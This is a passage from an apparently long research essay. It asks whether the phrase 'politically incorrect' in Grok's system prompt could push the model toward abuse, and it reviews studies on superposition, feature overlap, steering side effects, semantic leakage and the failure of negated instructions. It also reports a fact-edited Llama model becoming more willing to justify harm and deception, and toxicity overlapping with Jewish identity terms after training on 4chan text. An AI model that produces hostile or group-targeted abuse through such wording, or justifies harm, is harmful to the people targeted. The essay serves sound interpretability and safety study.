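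These examples are weak evidence about Grok's instruction. The prompt is a complaint about political correctness, whereas Grok's instruction permitted politically incorrect claims. Duan and colleagues also chose the published examples to show their method succeeding. They give no comparison with a neutral adjective, and "I'm sick of all the" may well lead to "crap" whichever adjective follows. Base models also produce toxic text easily. When Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each non-toxic prompt from GPT-3, about half the prompts produced at least one toxic result.

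A paraphrase test on a base model would come closer. It would compare how the model continues "Here are some politically incorrect but well-documented facts" with how it continues the same opening when "unpopular" replaces "politically incorrect". Human readers should judge the continuations, since a classifier may mainly detect swearing.

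## How concepts that occur together come to overlap inside a model

Suppose hostile writing is more common around "politically incorrect" than around "unpopular". Premise 2 is that a model trained on such text represents "politically incorrect" and hostility as directions that partly overlap. This is plausible only if something in training makes features overlap when they occur together.

### Superposition

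In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original. The networks gave the features directions that were not perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the network also picks up a weak signal for any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

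In most of this work the features were rare and unrelated to each other, so the interference was only noise. The networks kept it small by spreading the directions out. They also placed some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so that each feature produced only a negative signal in its partner. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then removed that signal.

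If overlap were only a way of saving space, it would reveal little about how people use a phrase. But saving space requires surprisingly little overlap. By a result known as the Welch bound, which Li and colleagues apply to superposition, when N features share M dimensions, the largest cosine similarity between any two of them, ignoring its sign, cannot be less than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) M)]

For 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015. A real model may not pack its features that efficiently, but similarities of 0.2 or 0.3 between particular features would suggest some other cause.

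### How overlap can help

One such cause is that features in real text are not unrelated. A passage that contains "Christmas" is more likely than most to contain "December". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks on passages from Wikipedia, recording only which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. The networks compressed this record into a few hundred numbers and then estimated, for every word, whether it had been present. The estimate for word i is

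f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

Here fᵢ is 1 if the passage contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the word's direction, and bᵢ is a bias, a constant that the network learns for each word. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from the other words. Each other word j in the passage adds the overlap between its direction and wᵢ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directions for "December" and "Christmas" have length 1 and overlap by 0.4, and that the bias for "Christmas" is −0.3. If a passage contains "December" but not "Christmas", the estimate for "Christmas" is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, a weak false signal. With a bias of −0.5, the sum would be −0.1, which the ReLU would turn into zero.

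The larger bias also weakens true signals. If "Christmas" appears without "December", its estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should be. If both words appear, the estimate is 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, because the overlap adds back 0.4 of the 0.5 that the bias subtracts. Since "Christmas" often appears with "December", the arrangement works well on average.

Prieto and colleagues found this effect in words related to the Beatles. When they gave the network "Beatles" or a band member's surname by itself, the network could hardly recover the word. It recovered these words fairly well in real passages, and the surrounding words improved its estimate for "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained that word.

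Overlap of this kind also keeps a network's weights small. Developers often train with weight decay, which penalises large weights. To recover every word by itself, a network needs a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of words. If it instead uses the main patterns of co-occurrence, it needs a total of only about the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenth as much. As this predicts, related words formed clusters when a network had 200 dimensions, and the clusters weakened at 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

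The ReLU does not remove every false signal. If "December" and "snow" each overlapped with "Christmas" by 0.4, a passage containing both would activate "Christmas" at 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 without mentioning it. If features in a language model combine in the same way, a prompt that mentions politically incorrect claims, biased media and a readiness to offend could activate hostility even though no single phrase would. This is speculation, but if it is right, testing one phrase at a time might miss the effect.

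Interference can also cancel out. When all twelve months appear in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" sum to nearly zero. A qualifier such as "well substantiated" might likewise offset a loaded phrase, if the qualifier's direction overlapped negatively with the direction for hostility.

These networks are much simpler than language models. They do not predict text, and they record which words a passage contains but not their order, so they represent "true but offensive" and "offensive but true" identically. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes whether neural networks mainly suppress interference or make use of it as an open question.

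### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls interference incidental when features share dimensions only to save space. Marine biology and abstract algebra rarely appear in the same text, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart. Interference is structural when the arrangement reflects a real relation between the features, as when a model places the days of the week in a circle.

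Premise 2 holds only if the interference is structural. If "politically incorrect" and abuse overlapped only incidentally, the overlap would be unrelated to how people use the phrase, and a model trained from different random starting weights would probably pair the phrase with something else. A structural overlap should recur as long as the training text stays the same. Comparing several training runs, or several models trained on similar text, would help to distinguish structural from incidental overlap.

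Structurally related concepts can also overlap negatively. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with the game of rock, paper, scissors, whose three features point to the corners of a triangle. The cosine similarity between any two of them is −0.5, so adding some "rock" to an activation reduces "paper". Evidence that a model relates two concepts therefore doesn't show that one strengthens the other.

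Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how word counts can produce structural overlap. They begin with simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector for each word from how often words occur near each other. Let r be the number of times more often two words occur together than chance would predict, so that the logarithm of r is their PMI. Given enough dimensions, the product of the two words' vectors comes close to

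2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

This product is 0 for unrelated words and nearly equals the PMI for weak associations. Suppose that hostility were a single word, and that it occurred ten times as often as chance near "politically incorrect" but only 2.5 times as often near "unpopular". The products would be about 1.6 and 0.9. In a model of this kind, "politically incorrect" would overlap more with hostility simply because of the co-occurrence counts.

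Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on words for months, years and places. January occurs more often with February than with August, and the theory predicts from such counts that the twelve months form a circle. They do so in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. In embeddings of moderate size, the circle remained after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the seasons, and their associations with each month were enough to put the months in order.

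That result suggests that filtering might leave much of the overlap in place. If we deleted every page that contains both "politically incorrect" and a slur, the phrase would still occur with other words that are common in hostile writing. But the mathematics applies to concepts that vary smoothly, such as time and location, and hostility may not behave the same way.

### Overlap between word meanings in language models

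In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and others found that people's ratings of words on different scales are correlated. For instance, people tend to rate things they call soft as kind, too. Three dimensions, roughly good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive, capture much of the variation across dozens of scales. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models. They used 301 words and 28 scales from a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated words.

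They examined the embedding matrix, which holds the vector that a model assigns to each token before any layer has processed it. To find a direction for a scale such as kind–cruel, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the results. A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and this direction. In Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale.

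Three components kept 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales. If the scales had been perpendicular, any three components would have kept only about 11%. In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of scales had cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosine similarity between two scales had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on those scales went together. The model had thousands of dimensions, more than enough to keep 28 directions apart, so most of this overlap is probably structural.

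Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one scale by 35% of its length, restored its original length, and asked the model which of two opposites from a different scale it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel".

These off-target effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points, enough to turn an even choice into 60% against 40%, though effects of this size required a large change to the word's vector. The effects were smaller but still clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with somewhat weaker relationships.

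Researchers can reduce this overlap by whitening the vectors. Whitening multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together across all tokens. The resulting vectors have uncorrelated coordinates and vary equally in every direction. In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed using whitening to isolate features so that researchers could change one with less effect on others.

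In Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison, however, whitening cut the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Some of the overlap therefore reflects what people know about words, and whitening removes part of that knowledge.

The study supports premise 2 in general terms. In real models, features that people associate do overlap, and the overlap can change the output. But Kozlowski and colleagues compared the models with survey answers rather than with counts of which words occur together. They also dropped the liberal–conservative scale, the one closest to political vocabulary, because its ratings varied too much to give reliable estimates.

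### Adding hostile text to the training data

The amount of training text about a feature may also affect how much it overlaps with others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a feature's direction, with length 1. A feature whose cosine similarities with the others are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.6 has an entanglement of 0.6. They ignore the sign because a direction that is opposite to one feature is the same as the direction for that feature's antonym. The measure records only the closest neighbour, so it does not show how many others are nearly as close, or whether the overlap is incidental or structural.

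Li and colleagues calculated this measure in a toy transformer, a small network with a design similar to a language model's. They generated its training text from three simple random processes with four distinct sequences each, and treated each of the 12 sequences as a feature. The network had only four dimensions, which gives a Welch bound of 0.43 for 12 features, but the features' average entanglement was about 0.8. When one process supplied little of the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues increased its share, their entanglement fell towards the average.

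They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4 plus enough text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Up to 20%, more 4chan text made the models more toxic when no steering was applied. But it also made the toxicity easier to remove by steering. The table compares models trained with and without 10% of 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

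| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the other model was with strong steering, and its general predictions worsened much less, as expected if toxicity had become less entangled with other features. With strong steering, however, the model trained on 4chan text lost more of its predictive ability than the other model did. The same setting may have steered that model more strongly.

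Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less entangled in models trained on more toxic text, but they measured entanglement only in the toy transformer. For Olmo, they report how easily they could reduce toxicity and how accurately probes could detect it. Adding 25% of 4chan text raised average probe accuracy by about one percentage point, and probes on more of the model's components had high accuracy. A probe can become more accurate without a change in overlap, for instance if toxic passages produce stronger activations along the same direction. Showing that overlap had fallen would have required comparing the toxicity direction with the directions for other features.

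They list the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in two models, one trained on C4 alone and one trained with 4chan text as well. They count about 6 toxic tokens in the C4 list and 11 in the other. The list for the model trained with 4chan text includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which are not in the C4 list. Antisemitic posts are common on 4chan, so the model's representation of toxicity may overlap with its representations of the people 4chan users abuse. Lists from two models are weak evidence, and they do not show how close each token is to the direction. Still, such an overlap could cause a prompt that activates hostility to produce abuse of a particular group.

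More hostile training text could therefore give toxicity a direction of its own, reducing its incidental overlap with unrelated concepts, but it could also strengthen toxicity's structural overlap with certain groups and phrases. Li and colleagues' toy transformer could not show this strengthening because its features were separate sequences that did not occur together.

### Side effects of steering and editing

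If overlap determines how changing one feature affects another, cosine similarity should predict the side effects of steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), using 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model at varying strengths towards every behaviour for which steering worked reliably, and used another language model to rate every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

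Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, and the median such effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%. Similarity to the direction for refusing requests poorly predicted the effect on refusals, so a low cosine similarity does not show that a direction is safe to use.

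This is partly because side effects often differ depending on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness led the model to admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like these. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict both effects in these pairs.

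Many of the effects also came from one general pattern, a dimension running from terse to elaborate replies that accounted for about 64% of the variance. Steering towards initiative, for example, tended to produce longer explanations too. A side effect may therefore reflect a broad change in how a model writes more than a close relation between two particular features. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this dimension.

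These results limit what can be concluded from Kozlowski and colleagues' experiment, but do not contradict it. Kozlowski and colleagues altered the vector for a single word and measured a choice between two other words. Ong and colleagues altered the activations throughout a reply and judged the whole text, so the remaining layers could do more to strengthen, cancel or redirect the change. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better when they accounted for those layers. They used ordinary text to learn how a change at the steered layer carries over to a later one, then applied a probe at the later layer. This method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major. A high cosine similarity between "politically incorrect" and abuse would therefore not establish how much abuse the phrase would produce.

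Stronger steering usually causes more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven kinds of unintended degradation into one score and finds that methods with adjustable strength generally cause more degradation as they become more effective. Some weak interventions improved unrelated behaviour. No steering method was better than plain prompting at both producing the desired concept and avoiding side effects. Wehner and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers and found that steering tends not to reduce a model's capabilities strongly, but they describe controlling several concepts at once as a remaining challenge. A steered model may well keep its scores on knowledge tests while its replies change in other ways.

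Such changes are easy to miss when researchers decide in advance what to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to search for them. One language model compares replies from before and after an intervention and describes how they differ. Another scores new replies against this description without being told which version of the model produced them. Pope and colleagues keep the description only if the scores reliably separate the two versions.

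They applied this method to a version of Llama-3-8B after editing ten facts in its weights. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change in the model's attitudes. The automated method confirmed an average of 41 out of 135 proposed differences on one set of prompts and 37 out of 50 on another. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm and deception. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the change had apparently spread to associated subjects. Association does not explain the ethical change as well, and the edits may have damaged the model more generally.

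Other changes had far fewer side effects. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama-2-7B model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed none of the 135 proposed differences on the first set of prompts and an average of 10 out of 50 on the second. The confirmed differences mostly concerned incomplete, vague or inaccurate answers.

Pope and colleagues tested the method by giving one copy of a model an extra instruction to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects. Researchers could also use it to compare two wordings of an instruction. They could give one copy "politically incorrect" and the other a paraphrase, then look for differences beyond the rate of abuse they had set out to count.

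### From single words to phrases in instructions

Most of the evidence for structural overlap concerns single words. An embedding matrix holds one vector per token, so it has no vector for "politically incorrect", which takes at least two tokens. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped 59 words from their analysis because the words did not correspond to single tokens. Averaging the vectors for "politically" and "incorrect" would not solve the problem, because neither word is offensive by itself and the phrase does not usually mean "mistaken about politics". The model has to form the phrase's association with offensiveness in later layers, where the activation for "incorrect" can include information from "politically".

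Overlap between token vectors may change considerably as the vectors pass through the model's layers. Kozlowski and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how the layers and the earlier words in a prompt change this overlap. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) addresses part of this question by following the average vector for each token from layer to layer. It finds that average statistics of the training text can account for much of how these vectors change, and that these statistics are strongly correlated with how often words occur together. Co-occurrence therefore probably still influences overlap beyond the embedding matrix.

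But an average over every use of "incorrect" mostly reflects wrong answers and faulty information. It is a poor guide to the activation for "incorrect" after "politically", and an even poorer one when the phrase is in an instruction to a chatbot. Instructions are a small and unusual part of the text from which a model learns the phrase. A model might represent "politically incorrect" differently in an instruction than in a forum post, particularly after post-training on many examples of instructions.

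Researchers could examine this directly by putting "politically incorrect" and several paraphrases into the same instruction and recording the activation at each layer at the end of each phrase. They would also need a direction for hostility, which they could derive from pairs of hostile and civil passages on the same subjects.

As an invented example, suppose the loaded phrase had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with this direction in the middle layers, while the paraphrases ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. If the gap also appeared with other instructions and in other training runs, it would be strong evidence for premise 2 in that kind of model. Given Ong and colleagues' results, researchers would still have to remove the overlapping part of the activation and see whether the replies changed.

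## Words that shift the output without being asserted

Premise 3 is that the rest of the instruction fails to keep hostility out of the model's replies. If it succeeded, a model could answer civilly even if it represented "politically incorrect" and hostility by overlapping directions. Researchers can test part of the premise without looking inside a model. They add a word that is logically irrelevant to the task, check whether the output shifts towards it, and then check whether a further instruction stops the shift.

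### Semantic leakage

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but liking the colour is no reason to drive one. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. It occurs when a word in the prompt influences output to which it is logically irrelevant. In another example, GPT-4o gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas.

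They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that leaves out the leaking concept. For the koala prompt, the control is just "His favorite food is". An automatic measure of similarity in meaning then compares both completions with the word "koalas", and the pair scores

- 1 if the completion of the full prompt is closer to the concept
- 0 if the completion of the control is closer
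- ½ if they are equally close

The leak rate is the average score as a percentage. If the concept made no difference, the full prompt and the control would give the closer completion equally often, and the leak rate would be 50%. If the full prompt gave the closer completion in 60 of 100 pairs, the control gave it in 30, and the other 10 were ties, the leak rate would be 65%. It measures how often the output moves towards the concept but not how far it moves.

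Across 13 GPT and Llama models, leak rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared completions. Their judgments gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a leak rate of 67%, versus 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. Leakage also appeared in Chinese and Hebrew, and in longer texts. When GPT-4o wrote about a child named Coral, it set the story by the sea. It also suggested blueberry pancakes to someone who wanted to use a blue pan.

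The idioms among the prompts are the most relevant to "politically incorrect". In one, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays at home because of an injury. GPT-4o said she had injured her ankle. "Cold feet" means nerves here, so the model had drawn on the literal sense, which the context ruled out. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested 60 names and set phrases that contain a colour. After a prompt with "rose-colored glasses", for example, one model made a T-shirt pink. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the average leak rate for these prompts was 64% by one similarity measure and 67% by another. If "politically incorrect" works like "cold feet", its abusive sense could affect a reply even when the phrase is clearly used in the other sense.

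More capable models can leak more. Gonen and colleagues found that Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions. In Smilga's tests, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, usually leaked least, apparently because the prompt had little effect on its output. It put a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. But in Wang's glossary experiment, where the prompt determined the right answer, larger and instruction-trained models showed less interference. Both results would follow if better models make more use of everything in the prompt. They would apply a rule that settles the answer if the prompt contained one, and otherwise fall back on whatever detail was there.

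The leak rate can mislead in comparisons like these because, as Smilga points out, it counts harmless repetition, such as calling a green house a "green house", as leakage. The highest rates in that study came mostly from a model that kept repeating the colour in the prompt.

### A concept that belongs to someone else

There is a defence of the school bus answer. People seldom mention a man's favourite colour for no reason, so a model might be trying to build a coherent character. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by attaching the concept to the wrong person. They put 246 prompts into three forms each, 738 in all:

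- He likes koalas. His favorite food is
- Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is
- Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is

A concept can leak into a model's output just by appearing in the text, even when it describes someone other than the person the prompt asks about. Chen and colleagues tested this on nine models: the base and instruction-trained versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If leakage came from building a profile of Henry, it should fall when the prompt asks about Michael. But with mismatched people, every model's leak rate stayed well above 50%, and four of the nine models leaked more than they did with matched people.

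They then applied the same idea to gender stereotypes, using 124 concepts such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. In the direct version of a prompt, a person engages with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." In the indirect version, the person only comes across it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." The control for the indirect version is "Someone was walking down the street." The model then gives the person's likely gender. Indirect mention of a concept associated with women raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all the concepts, indirect mention shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as direct mention did.

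For the four base models, Chen and colleagues also measured the probability of the next word straight after the first sentence, before any question about gender. The shift is

log [P(female) / P(male)] with the concept − log [P(female) / P(male)] with the control

where P(female) adds up words such as "she", P(male) adds up words such as "he", and the sign is reversed for concepts associated with men. The average shift was 0.81 for direct mention and 0.66 for indirect, or 81% as much, with a range of 63% to 92% across the models. A shift of 0.66 multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 1.9, and a shift of 0.81 by about 2.2.

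Some of the indirect prompts carry a little information, since someone whose friend is a midwife may be slightly more likely to be a woman. Others, such as the one about a spam email on knitting, carry almost none. Walking past a shop is much weaker evidence than shopping there, and a sensible reader would not give it four-fifths as much weight.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on grammar to limit the effect of a loaded phrase. Grok's instruction applies "politically incorrect" only to well-substantiated claims, but in this study, what a concept was attached to had little effect on the models' output. However, the prompts didn't instruct the models to ignore koalas when describing Michael's diet, and no answer about his diet would have been wrong.

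An association can sway a model's answer more easily when no answer is wrong. Suppose a model considers ten foods equally likely and an association triples the odds of one of them. The probability of that food rises from 10% to 25%. If the model gives 99% to the right answer to a factual question and 1% to a wrong one, tripling the odds of the wrong answer raises its probability only to about 3%. A request for Grok's opinion on a contested subject probably falls between these cases. It leaves the model more freedom than a factual question, but post-training should already have made slander improbable. Leak rates for favourite foods are therefore likely to exaggerate the effect of a loaded phrase on such replies.

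### Writing around a secret word

Telling a model to keep a concept out of its writing is a closer match to premise 3. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one written with a given secret. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A stronger version of the instruction told the model to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices associated with the secret. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the five models in the main study and two added as a check.

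| Model | "Do not mention or hint at it" | "Avoid anything associated with it" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |
| Grok 4 (added) | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (added) | 44.6 | 21.0 |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but it leaked through the theme. For example, when Sonnet's secret word was "violin", it described a slender stringed instrument of amber wood. The instruction had some effect. Without it, readers chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time for every model in the main study except Opus, for which they chose correctly 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

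The stronger instruction pushed most models below chance, and only DeepSeek's result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A score of 25% means that the reader usually picked the wrong story, because the writer had moved conspicuously far from its secret. When its secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

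GPT-5.4 scored below chance even with the milder instruction. Holtzman and West interpret this as a leak in reverse, but other models could not reliably identify the secret from its stories either. Opus was right 43% of the time and DeepSeek 50%, so GPT-5.4's stories may simply have revealed less than the other models' stories did.

They also gave models a decoy, a second word to focus on instead. With Llama, readers' accuracy at matching the real secret to its story fell to 51%, about chance, while they matched the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy took over part of the secret's influence in DeepSeek and Opus but failed with Sonnet. In 75 trials where a reader tried to name the word outright, it found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both from the same story. A qualifier might act as a decoy too. If "well substantiated" drew a reply towards sources and evidence, it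 could weaken the influence of "politically incorrect" without the model ever checking whether a claim was well substantiated.

Leakage depended heavily on the kind of writing. Short jokes showed none, since several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Jokes with a long set-up leaked in some models. Five-paragraph essays leaked only from Llama, even though the models could choose their own topics. Grok's replies on X are more restricted than a free story because they answer a particular message, so a phrase in the system prompt might affect them less than these scores suggest. The test prompts were also only a few sentences long, and Holtzman and West think that other influences in a longer, richer prompt might outweigh the secret. Grok had a long system prompt as well as the user's message.

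Leakage may, however, increase with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Most experiments on leakage and negation use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they could understate the effect in a system as large as Grok.

### "Do not" and "not"

A writer can keep a secret out of a story by choosing another subject. An instruction is harder to follow when it forbids the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, collected 2,500 questions with one natural single-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use that word. Rana first measured how probable the word was without the ban. When this probability was under 20%, the model broke the ban in 5% of its answers. When it was 80% or more, the figure was 44%. The fitted curve is

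P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

where P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban. By this formula, a word that the model would almost never have used has a 5% chance of appearing, and one that it was certain to use has a 45% chance. If qualifiers work in the same way, the clause in Grok's instruction would mostly hold when abuse was improbable to begin with, and fail more often when a user's message had already invited it.

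Naming a word in order to forbid it can also make the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in about one prompt in six. The share was 27% among prompts where the ban failed and the model used the word, and 13% among those where it did not. In another 40% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than ten percentage points, but not by enough to prevent the word. In the remaining failures, it made little difference.

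Rana located the effect by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Rana took the activation at the position where the answer begins in the run without the ban and copied it into the run with the ban. In the first 18 of the model's 28 layers, this changed nothing. In the last two layers, it raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.24 to 0.38 in prompts where the ban had worked, so the original activations had been suppressing the word. Where the ban had failed, patching the last eight layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely than it would have been without any instruction. Rana tested only one model, and redid every experiment for the current version of the paper after finding errors in the first version.

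Similarly, people find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for this effect in nine open models by placing up to 1,024 tokens of other text after an instruction of the form "do not mention X". They report that X became more probable just after the instruction in most models, though hardly at all in GPT-OSS-20B. But they compared this probability with the probability of X after the longest stretches of other text, or in prompts without the instruction. Any word becomes more probable soon after a prompt mentions it, so neither comparison separates the effect of "do not" from the effect of naming X.

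In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape, and told it to include a white bear, told it not to mention one, or said nothing about bears. Probes detected the concept most strongly in the activations when the prompt asked for it, less strongly when the prompt forbade it, and much less when the prompt didn't mention it. Forbidding the concept therefore weakened it but did not erase it. At the last token of the prompt, the trace of a forbidden concept was strongest in the first four layers and then faded, which is consistent with later layers applying the instruction.

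The effect on the output was small. The forbidden word never appeared in the descriptions that had to avoid it, though it appeared in 10% of those written from neutral prompts, which didn't mention it. The descriptions that avoided the word were closer to it in meaning than the neutral ones, but only by 0.012 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. When Llama had to avoid mentioning self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. If a qualifier left "politically incorrect" with only this much influence, nobody reading Grok's posts would notice it.

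Models do worse when a negation changes which answer is right. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models give the same answer after a question is negated in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. People rarely ask such a question, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a more worrying result from Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation.

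Models can make these errors even when they process the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but usually preferred "bird" less strongly than they did without the negation. Disabling some of the attention components, which kept promoting the familiar answer despite the negation, largely restored the right preference. The paper traces this bias to pretraining. Premise 3 describes the same kind of failure, which here occurs in a short sentence that has nothing to do with abuse.

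### Clauses that set a condition

"As long as they are well substantiated" is a condition rather than a negation. It doesn't name or forbid abuse, so it can't backfire in the way Rana describes. But it requires more of the model, which has to assess each claim to determine whether the permission applies.

No published experiment seems to combine a loaded phrase with a limiting clause and vary the two separately, as the paraphrase test would. Studies of leakage use words with strong associations but no condition, while studies of conditions use neutral words. *Test, then Route* studies rules like those in companies' real prompts, such as flagging an order if its total exceeds a limit. Its results indicate that models represent whether a condition is met in much the same way across languages and kinds of condition. Researchers might therefore be able to read from a model's activations whether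 it has judged a claim to be well substantiated. But comparing two numbers is far easier than weighing evidence, and "order total" has no unpleasant associations that could interfere with the judgment.

*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for following complex prompts, scores a conditional rule by splitting it into a yes-or-no question about whether the condition holds and a main rule that applies if it does. For Grok's clause, the question would be whether a claim is well substantiated, and the main rule would be not to shy away from making it. Scoring the two separately would distinguish a model that misjudges evidence from one that never considers it.

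The wording of a condition may affect how models treat it. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) asked models to judge statements such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". Their judgments depended partly on how probable the second half was given the first, and partly on whether the two halves were related in meaning. "Politically incorrect" and "well substantiated" may rarely occur together in web text, so a model could handle that pairing less reliably than a more familiar one. This is a guess, because judging a statement is a different task from obeying an instruction.

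*Don't Change My View* (2025) used Grok 4's published system prompt and a second version edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Its method for auditing ideological bias appeared to work even on a prompt that long, so the effect of an edit can remain detectable among many other instructions. But this edit changed what the prompt asked for, so the study did not test the effect of rewording alone.

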